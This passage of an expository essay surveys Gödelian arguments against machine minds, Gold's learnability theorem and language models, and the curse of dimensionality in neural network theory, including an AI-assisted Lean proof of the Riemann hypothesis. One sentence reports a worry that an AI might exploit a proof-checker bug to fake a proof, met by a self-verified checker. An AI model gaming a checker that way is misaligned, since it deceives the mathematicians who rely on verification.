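Premise 2 rests on the inference that if people can recognize that each step of the algorithm is sound, they can recognize that the whole algorithm is sound. Putnam, reviewing Penrose's next book, pointed out that people could have the first ability without the second. Every rule a mathematician relies on might be evident, and a program might generate exactly those rules, yet the program might be too complicated for anyone to know that it does so.

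The next book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains two arguments. The first uses computations that never stop:

1. Suppose a procedure A captures every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given a program and an input, A stops only if that program would run forever on that input.
2. List all programs that take one number as input. Applying A to program n with input n is itself a computation that depends only on n, so it is some program on the list, say number k.
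3. Run program k on input k. This is the same as asking A whether program k runs forever on input k. If it stopped, A would have certified that it never stops, which is impossible if A is sound. So it never stops, and A never certifies this.
4. Mathematicians who know that A is sound can follow step 3, and so they know something that A cannot establish.
5. So mathematicians do not ascertain truth by a procedure that they can know to be sound.

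The carefully worded conclusion follows, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose found that implausible, partly because he thought natural selection could hardly have favored an algorithm for advanced mathematics, but this is speculation about evolution that no theorem supports.

The second argument is more ambitious because nobody has to inspect the program and judge that it is sound. In David Chalmers's reconstruction of 1995, it goes roughly like this:

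1. A mathematician supposes that she is F, meaning that F captures everything she can establish with certainty.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "she is F." On the same supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. She can therefore see, still on the supposition, that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
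5. But whatever she can establish on this supposition is provable in F′, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
6. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

The argument now depends on step 2. Chalmers replied that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine. A simplified version involves a person who is certain that she is sound, and the statement S, "she cannot establish S with certainty." If she could establish S, then S would be true, because she is sound, and so she could not establish it. Hence she cannot establish S. But she can follow this reasoning herself, relying only on her knowledge that she is sound, and its conclusion is S, so she has established S after all. Because the contradiction requires no assumption about machines, the second argument gives no particular reason to reject mechanism, and it is at least as natural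 to reject step 2.

Penrose answered his critics in 1996. In reply to Chalmers, he restricted the claim of soundness to statements that some definite computation never stops. The restriction excludes troublesome statements like S, but it is hard to reconcile with step 3 because it also excludes "she is F".

The logician Solomon Feferman, also writing in 1995, listed technical errors in Penrose's account of the logic. Penrose replied that his case survived their correction, which seems right, but Feferman's other objection is harder to answer. Mathematicians find proofs through hunches, experience and insight, so a machine that derives theorems from axioms is a poor model of how they work, regardless of Gödel's theorems. Penrose answered worries about human error by saying that mathematicians can correct their mistakes by their own standards, so his argument can concern what they would believe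 after correction. But the argument is then about an idealized mathematician who is assumed to be consistent.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself argued only for an either-or conclusion, in a 1951 lecture first published in 1995. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out this conclusion using three collections of statements. F is what a given formal system proves, T is what is true, and K is what an idealized human mind could prove with no limit on time or memory. Everyone in the debate assumes that K contains only truths.

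Gödel's disjunction is that either no formal system F has exactly K as its theorems, or some mathematical truths lie outside K. To prove it, suppose that some F does have exactly K as its theorems. Then F proves only truths, so it is consistent, and by the incompleteness theorems there is a truth that F cannot prove. That truth is therefore outside K. Its negation is false, so K does not contain that either, and the idealized mind can never settle the question.

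Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first alternative, that the mind is not a machine, but did not think he could prove it. He noted that a finite rule might produce everything in K, but that people could then never know with mathematical certainty that all its results were correct. He thus identified the gap in Lucas's argument ten years before Lucas published it.

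Later logicians investigated whether a better argument could close the gap. Koellner uses the formal theory EAT, which has axioms for arithmetic, truth and K. These axioms strongly favor the opponents of mechanism, because they describe an idealized mind that knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. This mind also draws every consequence of what it knows, makes no errors, and knows that it knows whatever it knows.

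EAT proves Gödel's disjunction but not the stronger claim that the mind is not a machine. William Reinhardt had shown in the 1980s that such a mind cannot know, of any particular program, that the program lists exactly what the mind knows. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that the mind can consistently know that some such program exists, as long as it does not know which, and this makes Benacerraf's conclusion exact. An opponent of mechanism therefore needs a principle about human knowledge that is not in EAT, but Koellner thinks EAT already includes everything that Lucas and others assumed. In the second part of the study, he extended the analysis to Penrose's second argument, which requires a more flexible notion of truth, and found that this argument also fails.

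None of this proves that minds are machines. Koellner is skeptical of the terms of the debate because it is not clear what an "idealized human mind" is.

### Machines that make mistakes

Lucas's premise 1, that a machine's assertions are the theorems of a formal system, does not fit a modern language model. The model's program is computable, since arithmetic determines the next token from the weights, the text so far and a list of random numbers. A consistent formal system could describe that arithmetic, with theorems such as "on this input, the model outputs this token." But the sentences the model writes are not theorems of that system. Similarly, if a faulty calculator displays 54 for 7 × 8, an exact and consistent description of its circuits would imply that it displays 54, but not that 7 × 8 is 54.

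Gödel's theorems apply to what a model asserts only if its assertions are the theorems of a consistent system. A model that affirms something in one conversation and denies it in another does not meet that condition, so the theorems do not prevent it from writing down G. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing made the general point that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and said that several theorems come close to proving this. He added that these theorems imply nothing about how much intelligence a machine might display if it makes no pretence of infallibility.

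Lucas disagreed, arguing that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results, and that only a fundamentally inconsistent one would escape. A simple program is a counterexample. It provisionally accepts every statement of the form "this computation never stops". It runs all the computations side by side, a few steps at a time, and withdraws a statement whenever its computation stops. The program makes infinitely many mistakes but corrects every one, so the statements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones.

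A Gödel statement can be put in this form, because it amounts to the claim that a search through all of F's proofs never finds a proof of G. The program therefore permanently accepts the Gödel statement of every consistent system. The first theorem does not rule this out, because no program can list the statements that are permanently accepted, so they do not form an effectively axiomatized system. However, nobody watching the program can tell, in general, whether it will later withdraw a statement it now accepts.

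Turing's theorem about which programs stop still limits any machine that must give final answers, including a neural network, but there is no evidence that people can do better.

### Language models and the Riemann hypothesis

Penrose has kept to his view. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation that the Foundational Questions Institute posted in November 2026, he explained why he thinks consciousness is beyond computable physics and how the collapse of the quantum wave function might be involved. Guerzhoy classifies the Gödelian argument, when people apply it to language models, as a claim that human-level language is uncomputable, often with the implication that human thought is not an ordinary computation.

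Recent AI counts against the first of these claims much more than the second. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. He points out that nobody had to build in self-reference to achieve this, though Penrose and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had both considered it central to whether AI could succeed. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem as a by-product of learning to discuss everything else. Aaronson leaves open whether Penrose is right about consciousness.

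New applications of incompleteness to AI continue to appear, including theorems about whether people can trust or contain an AI system. Buono's draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) goes further than most. It concludes that every coherent and sufficiently expressive finite system, including a language model, cannot originate the theorem that its own limits exist. Buono allows that the system could understand this theorem if someone else communicated it.

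The requirement of coherence already excludes a model that contradicts itself. The conclusion is also too strong for ordinary formal systems. Standard arithmetic can express its own consistency, and it proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, so it can derive a statement of its own limits. Buono's argument also relies on the claim that a program can decide which statements are derivable by enumerating all derivations. Enumeration will eventually confirm that any derivable statement is derivable, but it never confirms that a statement is underivable. For consistent systems with enough arithmetic, no program can decide which statements are derivable.

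On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

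This is strong evidence against the popular idea that Gödel's theorems prevent computers from doing deep mathematics. It does not refute Lucas, who granted that machines might outdo people at any particular task. The incompleteness theorems also gave no reason to expect a machine to fail here. They left open the possibility that the Riemann Hypothesis was true but unprovable from the usual axioms, but then human mathematicians using those axioms would have failed too. The proof has now ruled this out, since Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A program that simply listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have reached one, though not in any practical amount of time. A defender of Penrose can also reply that a person worked with Claude, and that producing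 a proof is different from understanding it.

The second theorem does affect how far anyone can trust proof checkers. AI models had become good at finding bugs in these programs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker that comes with its own proof that it never accepts a false statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe that proof as holding "relative to set theory". Some such qualification is unavoidable. A proof that the checker accepts only truths implies that the logic it checks is consistent, and a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust set theory because it seems to describe something coherent and because a century of work has turned up no contradiction. Those are good reasons, but they don't provide the certainty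 about consistency that Lucas's argument needs.

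## Gold's theorem and whether language can be learned from examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for some fairly simple collections of languages, no strategy guarantees that a learner who hears only grammatical sentences will ever settle on the right language. Many linguists and psychologists took this as evidence that children have innate knowledge of grammar, and some concluded that no learner could pick up syntax from statistics alone. The theorem is correct, but it requires the learner to succeed on every possible sequence of sentences, including sequences designed to mislead it, which children do not have to do.

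### Identification in the limit

Gold treated a language as the set of its grammatical sentences. The target is one language from a known class. The learner receives sentences of the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every sentence of the target eventually appears. Gold called such a sequence a text. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. To identify the class, it must do this for every text of every language in the class. There is no deadline, and the learner need not know when it has succeeded.

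Nobody tells the learner that a string is ungrammatical. A learner that guesses too large a language will therefore never hear a sentence that contradicts the guess.

Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language L. To prove it, list the sentences of L as s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and let Lₙ be the finite language made up of the first n. Suppose that some learner identifies the whole class, and build a text for it as follows:

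1. Present s₁ repeatedly until the learner guesses L₁. It must do so eventually, because s₁ repeated forever is a text for L₁.
2. Add s₂, and keep presenting s₁ and s₂ until the learner guesses L₂. It must do so eventually, because otherwise the sequence would be a text for L₂ on which it fails.
3. Add s₃ and continue in the same way forever.

The sequence contains every sentence of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner guesses L₁, then L₂, then L₃ and so on, and never settles on L. This contradicts the assumption that the learner identifies the whole class.

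The class of context-free languages, which simple phrase-structure rules generate, contains every finite language and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify it from text. A learner can identify the finite languages alone by always guessing exactly the set of sentences it has heard so far. Gold also proved that a learner can identify the context-free languages, and many more, if someone tells it which strings are ungrammatical.

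### The argument for innate grammar

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, reconstructs the usual argument roughly like this:

1. If nothing constrains which languages a child considers, then either the child learns which strings are ungrammatical from others or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. Children do not get that information.
3. Children do learn their languages.
4. So there are constraints, and they must be innate.

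Gold wrote that if identification in the limit is the right model, either the class of possible human languages is smaller than it seemed, or children receive corrections that nobody has recognized, or something restricts the texts they hear. Johnson cites the linguist Edwin Williams's fairly modest conclusion that human languages must have very special properties if children learn them from positive examples alone. Johnson also criticizes Steven Pinker, and Martin Nowak and colleagues, for using the theorem to draw conclusions about whether children need negative evidence.

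Alexander Clark's thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, quotes a bolder version, according to which Gold showed that "no procedure (statistical or other) exists that could learn a language" without nontrivial prior assumptions. Taken literally, this misstates the theorem, which concerns whether a learner can identify every language in a class. A single language is trivially learnable, since a learner that always guesses English identifies English. No learner succeeds on every class, so any successful learner must favor some languages over others. But the theorem does not imply that this preference is innate or specific to grammar.

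Opponents of innate grammar have misread the theorem too. Terrence Deacon attributed the difficulty to the complexity of individual grammars, but it depends only on the relations between languages. An infinite class of very complex languages is easy to identify if no two share a sentence, because the first sentence is enough to identify the language. Fiona Cowie thought that the theorem applied only to learners that test every logically possible grammar, and that a learner with a few general-purpose preferences would be exempt, but it covers every learner, whatever its preferences or memory.

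### Changing the assumptions

The theorem assumes a very large class, texts in any order, no probabilities and exact identification. Changing any of these can change the result.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify from arbitrary texts. For each language in the class, there must be a finite set of its sentences, called a telltale, that isn't contained in any proper subset of the language that also belongs to the class. Gold's class doesn't meet this condition, because every finite set of sentences from L is also contained in some Lₙ. Other infinite classes do meet it. For example, let the nth language contain all strings of a's whose length is a multiple of n. A learner can identify this class by guessing that n is the greatest common divisor of the lengths it has seen. An innate restriction to a suitable class would therefore solve Gold's problem,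 as nativists say, but it isn't the only solution.

Gold also showed that if a program of a certain simple kind produces the text, a learner can identify any language whose sentences a computer can list. The learner goes through all such programs in order and guesses the language of the first one that matches the text so far. Every program that would produce a different text eventually makes a wrong prediction and is ruled out. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this result, but it shows how much learnability depends on the order of the sentences.

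Treating sentences as random draws is more realistic than letting them come in any order, as Gold did. Suppose that the target is L and that half of what people say lies outside L₃. If sentences come at random, the chance that 20 in a row belong to L₃ is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The absence of other sentences is then strong evidence against L, whereas in Gold's model they can be missing for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. In 1969 James Horning used probabilities to obtain positive results for a kind of grammar that Gold's theorem had seemed to rule out. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) criticizes linguists who relied on Gold for ignoring this work.

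In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi described an idealized learner that can learn any computable language from positive examples alone, as long as a computable random process generates them. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) cites this result as undermining the view that learners need substantial built-in knowledge of language. But Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that the learner relies on calculations that no computer can carry out. They add that every known method for learning all computable languages needs infeasible amounts of time and data. Chater and Vitányi's result therefore counters the claim that such learning is impossible in principle, but it does not explain how children learn language.

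Johnson's main objection is that the argument uses "learn" in two senses. A class of languages is "acquirable" if almost any normal child, in almost any normal environment, learns the language or something close enough to it by about the age of five. Acquisition is easier than Gold's task because the environment is normal and the result can be approximate, but harder because there is a deadline. Neither kind of learnability implies the other. Premise 3 is obviously true if "learn" means "acquire", but Gold's theorem supports premise 1 only if "learn" means "identify in the limit". The argument needs one meaning throughout, and nobody has shown that it works with either.

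Clark likewise objects that requiring success on all texts is too strict. Yet in a 2011 book on linguistic nativism, Clark and Shalom Lappin proposed algorithms for restricted subclasses of grammars, such as some context-free grammars. Kodner and colleagues see this as a concession to nativism. Clark and Lappin do concede that feasible learning needs restrictions, but these need not amount to an inborn grammar.

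### Language models and impossible languages

Language models are statistical learners, and in their main phase of training they see text without labels for ungrammatical strings, yet they write fluent, grammatical prose. There is also evidence that they use syntactic information internally. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural inside a model, which then became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. The claim that statistical learners cannot acquire syntax was therefore wrong. Gold's theorem is unaffected, because nobody requires a language model to identify a language exactly from every possible text.

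Some critics now object that the models can learn too much. In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that the models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning that a language no human could learn would be as easy for them to learn as a real one.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled each sentence's words, at random or by a fixed rule, and others reversed all or part of the sentence. In the subtlest versions, a marker for singular or plural came four words or tokens after the verb instead of right after it. They trained five models per language and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

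In each group, the models learned the version closest to English most efficiently. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences. The differences for reversals and misplaced markers were small. The random shuffles are weak evidence of a humanlike preference, since a perfect learner would also find a random order harder to predict. Fixed shuffles are a better test because the original sentence can be recovered from them.

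Later results were mixed. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the experiment with nine languages. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They used a different tokenizer and training schedule, and they grant that such choices could affect the outcome, but argue that a sound method should not be so sensitive to them. *Anything Goes?* (2025), also a multilingual study, found some humanlike biases, but not a full match with human ones.

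Jia, Zhang and colleagues report in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) that the gap shrinks in larger models. A fixed shuffle raised perplexity by 58 percent for GPT-2 but by only 17 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters. However, the larger models had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, so this is not the same test. Within the 14-billion-parameter model's family, the gap stayed near 22 percent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

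These experiments are more relevant to whether language models resemble human learners than to whether syntax is learnable. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that success on even some impossible languages is evidence against this resemblance. Futrell and Mahowald, who also coauthored the Kallini study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that people may not pass this test either. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. The evidence does not establish that models cannot distinguish possible from impossible languages, or that they share human biases.

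### Generating without identifying

A speaker has to produce valid sentences, which is a different task from naming the correct grammar. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's arbitrary texts but requires only that, from some point on, every string the learner produces be new and belong to the target language. The paper proves that this is possible for any finite or infinite list of infinite languages.

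Their simplest example uses numbers in place of sentences. The target is an arithmetic progression that goes on forever, either upward only or in both directions. No learner can always identify it, because it may never be clear whether there is a first term. But after seeing 7 and 12, a learner can safely say 17, 22, 27 and so on, because every such progression that contains 7 and 12 also contains those numbers.

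In the general case, the algorithm works through a numbered list of candidate languages. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier candidate that does not contain it lacks some sentence of the target and is ruled out when that sentence appears. Each critical language lies inside all the earlier critical ones. At step t, the algorithm takes the last critical language among the first t candidates and outputs a new string from it. Eventually that language is either the target or a part of it, so the string is valid, even though the algorithm may never identify which language is the target.

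The drawback is that the output may come from an ever smaller part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, in general, a large family of generators cannot both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language. But *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) describes a 2025 algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that covers at least an eighth of the target language in the long run.

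Other successors add restrictions. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) cites a proof that generation can be computationally hard even where it is possible in principle. *GenLimitLib* (2026) presents a library of formal proofs in this area and uses it to connect results from different papers. One paper had given three languages that defeat a generator that can remember only its previous guess. The researchers used the library to show that the same three can defeat a generator with unlimited memory if it must name a language from the list and an opponent can mix the generator's earlier outputs into the examples.

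Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that a learner can produce correct sentences without ever being able to identify the grammar. This theorem, too, can be read too broadly. It does not explain why language models work, because its algorithm is not a neural network and has no general limit on how long it can take.

### How much data a child needs

The best nativist reply does not depend on Gold's theorem. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, whereas GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, which a child would need 30,000 years to hear. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the underlying argument that children must have biases specific to language, because their input is limited, ambiguous and consistent with many generalizations, yet they reliably arrive at the right one.

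Language models' success with enormous amounts of text does not answer this. Experiments with less text are more relevant. Ziv and colleagues trained each model on about 90 million tokens, or nine years of a child's input at Kodner's upper estimate. But low perplexity does not show that a model has a child's command of grammar, and Kodner and colleagues warn that models often pass grammar tests by exploiting accidental cues.

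Kodner and colleagues are right that learning from so little data requires some bias. They ask what such biases could be if not a form of universal grammar, the innate system that Chomsky proposed. Futrell and Mahowald answer that they could be soft preferences, some of them useful far beyond language. One example is a tendency to expect words that predict each other to be close together. A model that reached adult command of syntax from a child's amount of input would show that its own built-in preferences were enough. Gold's theorem cannot settle whether such a model is possible, because it sets no limit on the amount of data or on computing time, which the intractability proofs that Guerzhoy discusses do limit.

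## The curse of dimensionality

Unlike Gold's theorem, the curse of dimensionality is about how many examples a learner needs. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. Some researchers concluded that machines could not learn to see from raw images unless people first designed much of the solution by hand. The theorems are correct, but they cover every smooth function, and the functions people want machines to learn seem much easier than the hardest of these.

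### Grids and rates

Suppose a function takes d numbers between 0 and 1, and a learner knows only that similar inputs give similar outputs. The learner then needs an example near every possible input. A grid with spacing ε has about 1/ε points along each side, so covering the d-dimensional cube takes about (1/ε)^d points. With a spacing of 0.1, that is 10 points when d is 1, 100 when d is 2 and 10 billion when d is 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this method as essentially a lookup table. A better method would still need about as many examples, because a function that is merely continuous can vary independently in each cell of the grid.

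Assuming more smoothness helps. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out by how much. If the function has s well-behaved derivatives and the learner sees n noisy examples, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is a minimax rate, meaning that some method achieves it for every function in the class and no method can guarantee a faster rate for all of them.

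The exponent comes from a compromise. A simple method predicts the output at a point by averaging the examples within a distance of about σ. For s = 2, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, give its expected squared error as

C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴.

The first term is due to noise, since only about nσ^d examples are close enough to average. The second arises because the function's values at those examples differ slightly from its value at the point being estimated. Shrinking σ reduces the second term but increases the first. The best compromise is σ proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), which makes both terms proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)), Stone's rate.

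A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so d = 3,072. With s = 2, the exponent is −4/3,076, or −1/769, and halving the squared error takes 2^769 times as much data.

| Number of inputs | Data needed to halve the squared error, with s = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times as much |
| 100 | 67 million times as much |
| 3,072 | about 3 × 10²³¹ times as much |

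The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the function had 1,536 well-behaved derivatives, four times as much data would be enough, but that is a very strong assumption.

Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. The squared distance between two random points in the cube is a sum of d independent terms that average 1/6. For d = 3,072, the sum is about 512, with a standard deviation of about 11, so nearly all distances are between 21.9 and 23.3. Even the nearest of a million random examples would be only about 5 percent closer than a typical one. A method that relies on similar examples would then have almost none to use. However, this calculation treats the inputs as independent, whereas neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

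### The argument for building in the solution

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this reasoning to neural networks. They divided a learner's error into bias, which comes from wrong assumptions, and variance, which comes from depending too much on the particular training examples. A method that assumes little has low bias but high variance, and only more data can reduce both. They concluded that training sets of reasonable size could not make both small on interesting problems. In vision, they argued, the examples never cover the space of possible images, so the machine has to extrapolate, and nothing ensures that it will do so correctly.

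In "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat concluded that learning complex tasks is "essentially impossible" without carefully designed biases. For a machine to recognize objects in real scenes, they argued, designers would have to build in the important properties, for instance by choosing a suitable representation of the data. They also saw no reason to expect networks with hidden units to do much better than older statistical methods.

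Their experiments with handwritten digits seemed to support this. On images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels, a network trained by backpropagation did about as well as a method that looks up the most similar training images, comparing them pixel by pixel. The lookup method did significantly better than the network when they replaced the pixel comparison with a hand-designed measure of how much one digit has to be deformed to match another.

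Geman and colleagues knew that problems with many inputs can sometimes be solved. General Motors had used 470 examples with 80 process variables to cut the scrap rate in a casting process by over 75 percent. They explained that the engineers only had to find one region of good settings, which is much easier than learning how every setting affects the result.

They were right that a learner needs some bias. But a convergence rate for the worst smooth function does not imply that all methods do equally badly on images of digits, or that the bias must be specific to the task. They acknowledged that general bounds on the number of examples, which assume almost nothing about the function, were a kind of "worst case analysis". Their pessimism about vision also depended on visual tasks being close to that worst case, and they had only small experiments to support this.

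Six years later, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues reported in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that learning from pixels could replace hand-made features. They explained that designers had needed such features because earlier classifiers could handle only a few inputs and easily separated classes. Faster computers, larger datasets and better learning methods had changed this. Their convolutional networks outperformed all the other methods they compared on handwritten digits, and a commercial system that used one was reading several million bank checks a day.

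In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers sees only a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch. This design builds in a bias, and LeCun and colleagues agreed with Geman and colleagues that no method works without prior knowledge. But the bias is about images in general, so the network still has to learn what a 7 looks like. The same approach later worked for photographs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 color pixels, and networks trained on these alone classify more than 95 percent of new images correctly.

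### Turning the argument against kernel methods

In 2005 Bengio and colleagues used the curse of dimensionality to argue for more ambitious learning methods. Their target was kernel machines, which were then very popular. With a Gaussian kernel, such a machine computes

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²),

where the xᵢ are training examples and training chooses the weights αᵢ. Each term fades quickly with distance, so the prediction at x depends mostly on nearby examples.

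Bengio and colleagues proved that such a machine needs at least 2^(d−1) terms to compute the parity of d bits, if all the terms have the same width and are centered on strings of bits. For 30 bits, that is more than 500 million training examples. Parity is difficult because the nearest neighbors of each string all have the opposite parity. But if the terms can be centered anywhere, d + 1 of them are enough.

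Bengio and colleagues argued that functions with so many variations can be learnable without detailed knowledge of the task, because a function can vary a great deal and still have a short description. A program for parity takes one line, so a learner that favored short programs could find it from few examples. They called for "non-local" methods, which can generalize far from the training examples, but did not specify deep networks.

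In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), Bengio and LeCun argued that networks with many layers can represent some highly varying functions compactly by building complicated features out of simpler ones. They described designing features by hand for each new task as "defeatism". They also thought that the difficulty of learning a function depends more on how much it varies than on how many inputs it has. A function of one input can oscillate too fast to learn from a modest sample, and a function of thousands of inputs can be nearly flat.

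Bengio and LeCun's bet on deep networks was a good one, but the theorem about kernels could not establish it. Proving that one class of machines fails on parity does not show that another succeeds, and deep networks have trouble with parity too. They needed evidence that deep networks do better on the tasks people care about, and they relied on image recognition experiments for it.

### Barron's theorem

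Stone's rate applies to the class of all functions with s derivatives, so a learner can beat it if the target belongs to a smaller class. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found such a class for networks with one hidden layer. Many functions f can be written as a combination of waves with different directions and frequencies. Barron defined a number C_f by adding up the sizes of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency, so rapid oscillation makes C_f large. He proved that for any f with finite C_f, on a ball of radius r, some network with n hidden units has an average squared error of at most

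(2rC_f)²/n.

Doubling the number of units halves this bound, whatever the number of inputs, d. A method that fixes n functions in advance and adjusts only how much of each to use cannot guarantee an error below the order of (1/n)^(2/d) for the same class. With 3,072 inputs, halving that error would take 2^1,536 times as many functions. The network's advantage comes from adjusting the hidden units to fit the target.

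The proof uses random sampling. Barron showed that f is an average over infinitely many possible hidden units, each suitably scaled. If we choose n of them at random and average those, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/n. As in an opinion poll, the size of the population doesn't matter. At least one choice of n units must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a network that accurate exists.

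Barron cautioned that C_f is often exponentially large in d, in which case the network has to be too. He gave many examples in which C_f grows only like d or the square root of d, but having many derivatives does not ensure such slow growth. He also noted that nobody had an algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for this class in polynomial time. He had avoided the curse in the accuracy of approximation but, in his words, "not in terms of computational complexity".

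Barron's 1994 paper *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* extended the result to learning from N examples, bounding the squared error by a quantity of order C_f √((d/N) log N). Halving the bound takes a little more than four times as much data. But for 50,000 images (N) with 3,072 inputs each (d), the square root is about 0.8, so the bound guarantees little unless C_f is small.

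This does not contradict Stone's theorem. Stone's formula also gives an error proportional to 1/√N when s = d/2, and Barron showed that slightly more than d/2 well-behaved derivatives are enough to make C_f finite. C_f is also finite for some much rougher functions, but it is infinite for many functions with only two derivatives.

### Functions built from simple parts

A function of many inputs may be a composition of functions that each take only a few. For example, a function of eight inputs could combine them in pairs, combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two. That takes seven functions of two inputs each. With a spacing of 0.1, a grid for each of the seven has 100 points, which makes 700 in total, compared with 100 million for a grid over all eight inputs.

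Tomaso Poggio and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2017. As *Position* (2025) summarizes it, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters to approximate such a function to accuracy ε, while a deep network whose connections follow the composition needs only about dε^(−2). Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved a corresponding result about data in 2020. Up to logarithmic factors, the rate at which a suitable deep network's error falls as data is added depends on the number of inputs to each part, not the total number. If every part has two inputs and two derivatives, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data, even with 3,072 inputs overall.

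Recent work has generalized these results. Schmidt-Hieber's networks had mostly zero weights, whereas *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) covers ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The rate again depends on the largest number of inputs to any part. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) limit the overall size of the weights instead of their number, and prove bounds on approximation and prediction error for a wide range of compositions.

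Both Huang and colleagues and *Position* point out that every function a computer can compute efficiently is a composition of this kind. This makes the theory widely applicable, but it also means that compositional structure can't fully explain why deep learning works. Gradient descent fails to learn parity on long inputs, for example, even though parity has exactly the structure that these theorems require. The formula a + b − 2ab is smooth, has two inputs and gives the parity of two bits, and applying it repeatedly gives the parity of any number of them.

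### Data with fewer dimensions than inputs

The data may also occupy only a small part of the space. Photographs of one object on a turntable under a dimmable lamp have thousands of pixel values but vary in only two ways, the object's angle and the lamp's brightness. Bengio and colleagues noted that when data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, only the dimension of that surface affects a method based on nearest neighbors.

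Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated this intrinsic dimension for standard image collections in 2021 and found values in the tens at most, far below the number of pixels. This removes most of the curse, but with an intrinsic dimension of 30 and s = 2, Stone's formula still implies that halving the squared error takes about 360 times as much data, and quartering it takes about 130,000 times as much. Low dimension is therefore unlikely to explain how well networks learn from images unless the functions are also very smooth or have some other helpful structure.

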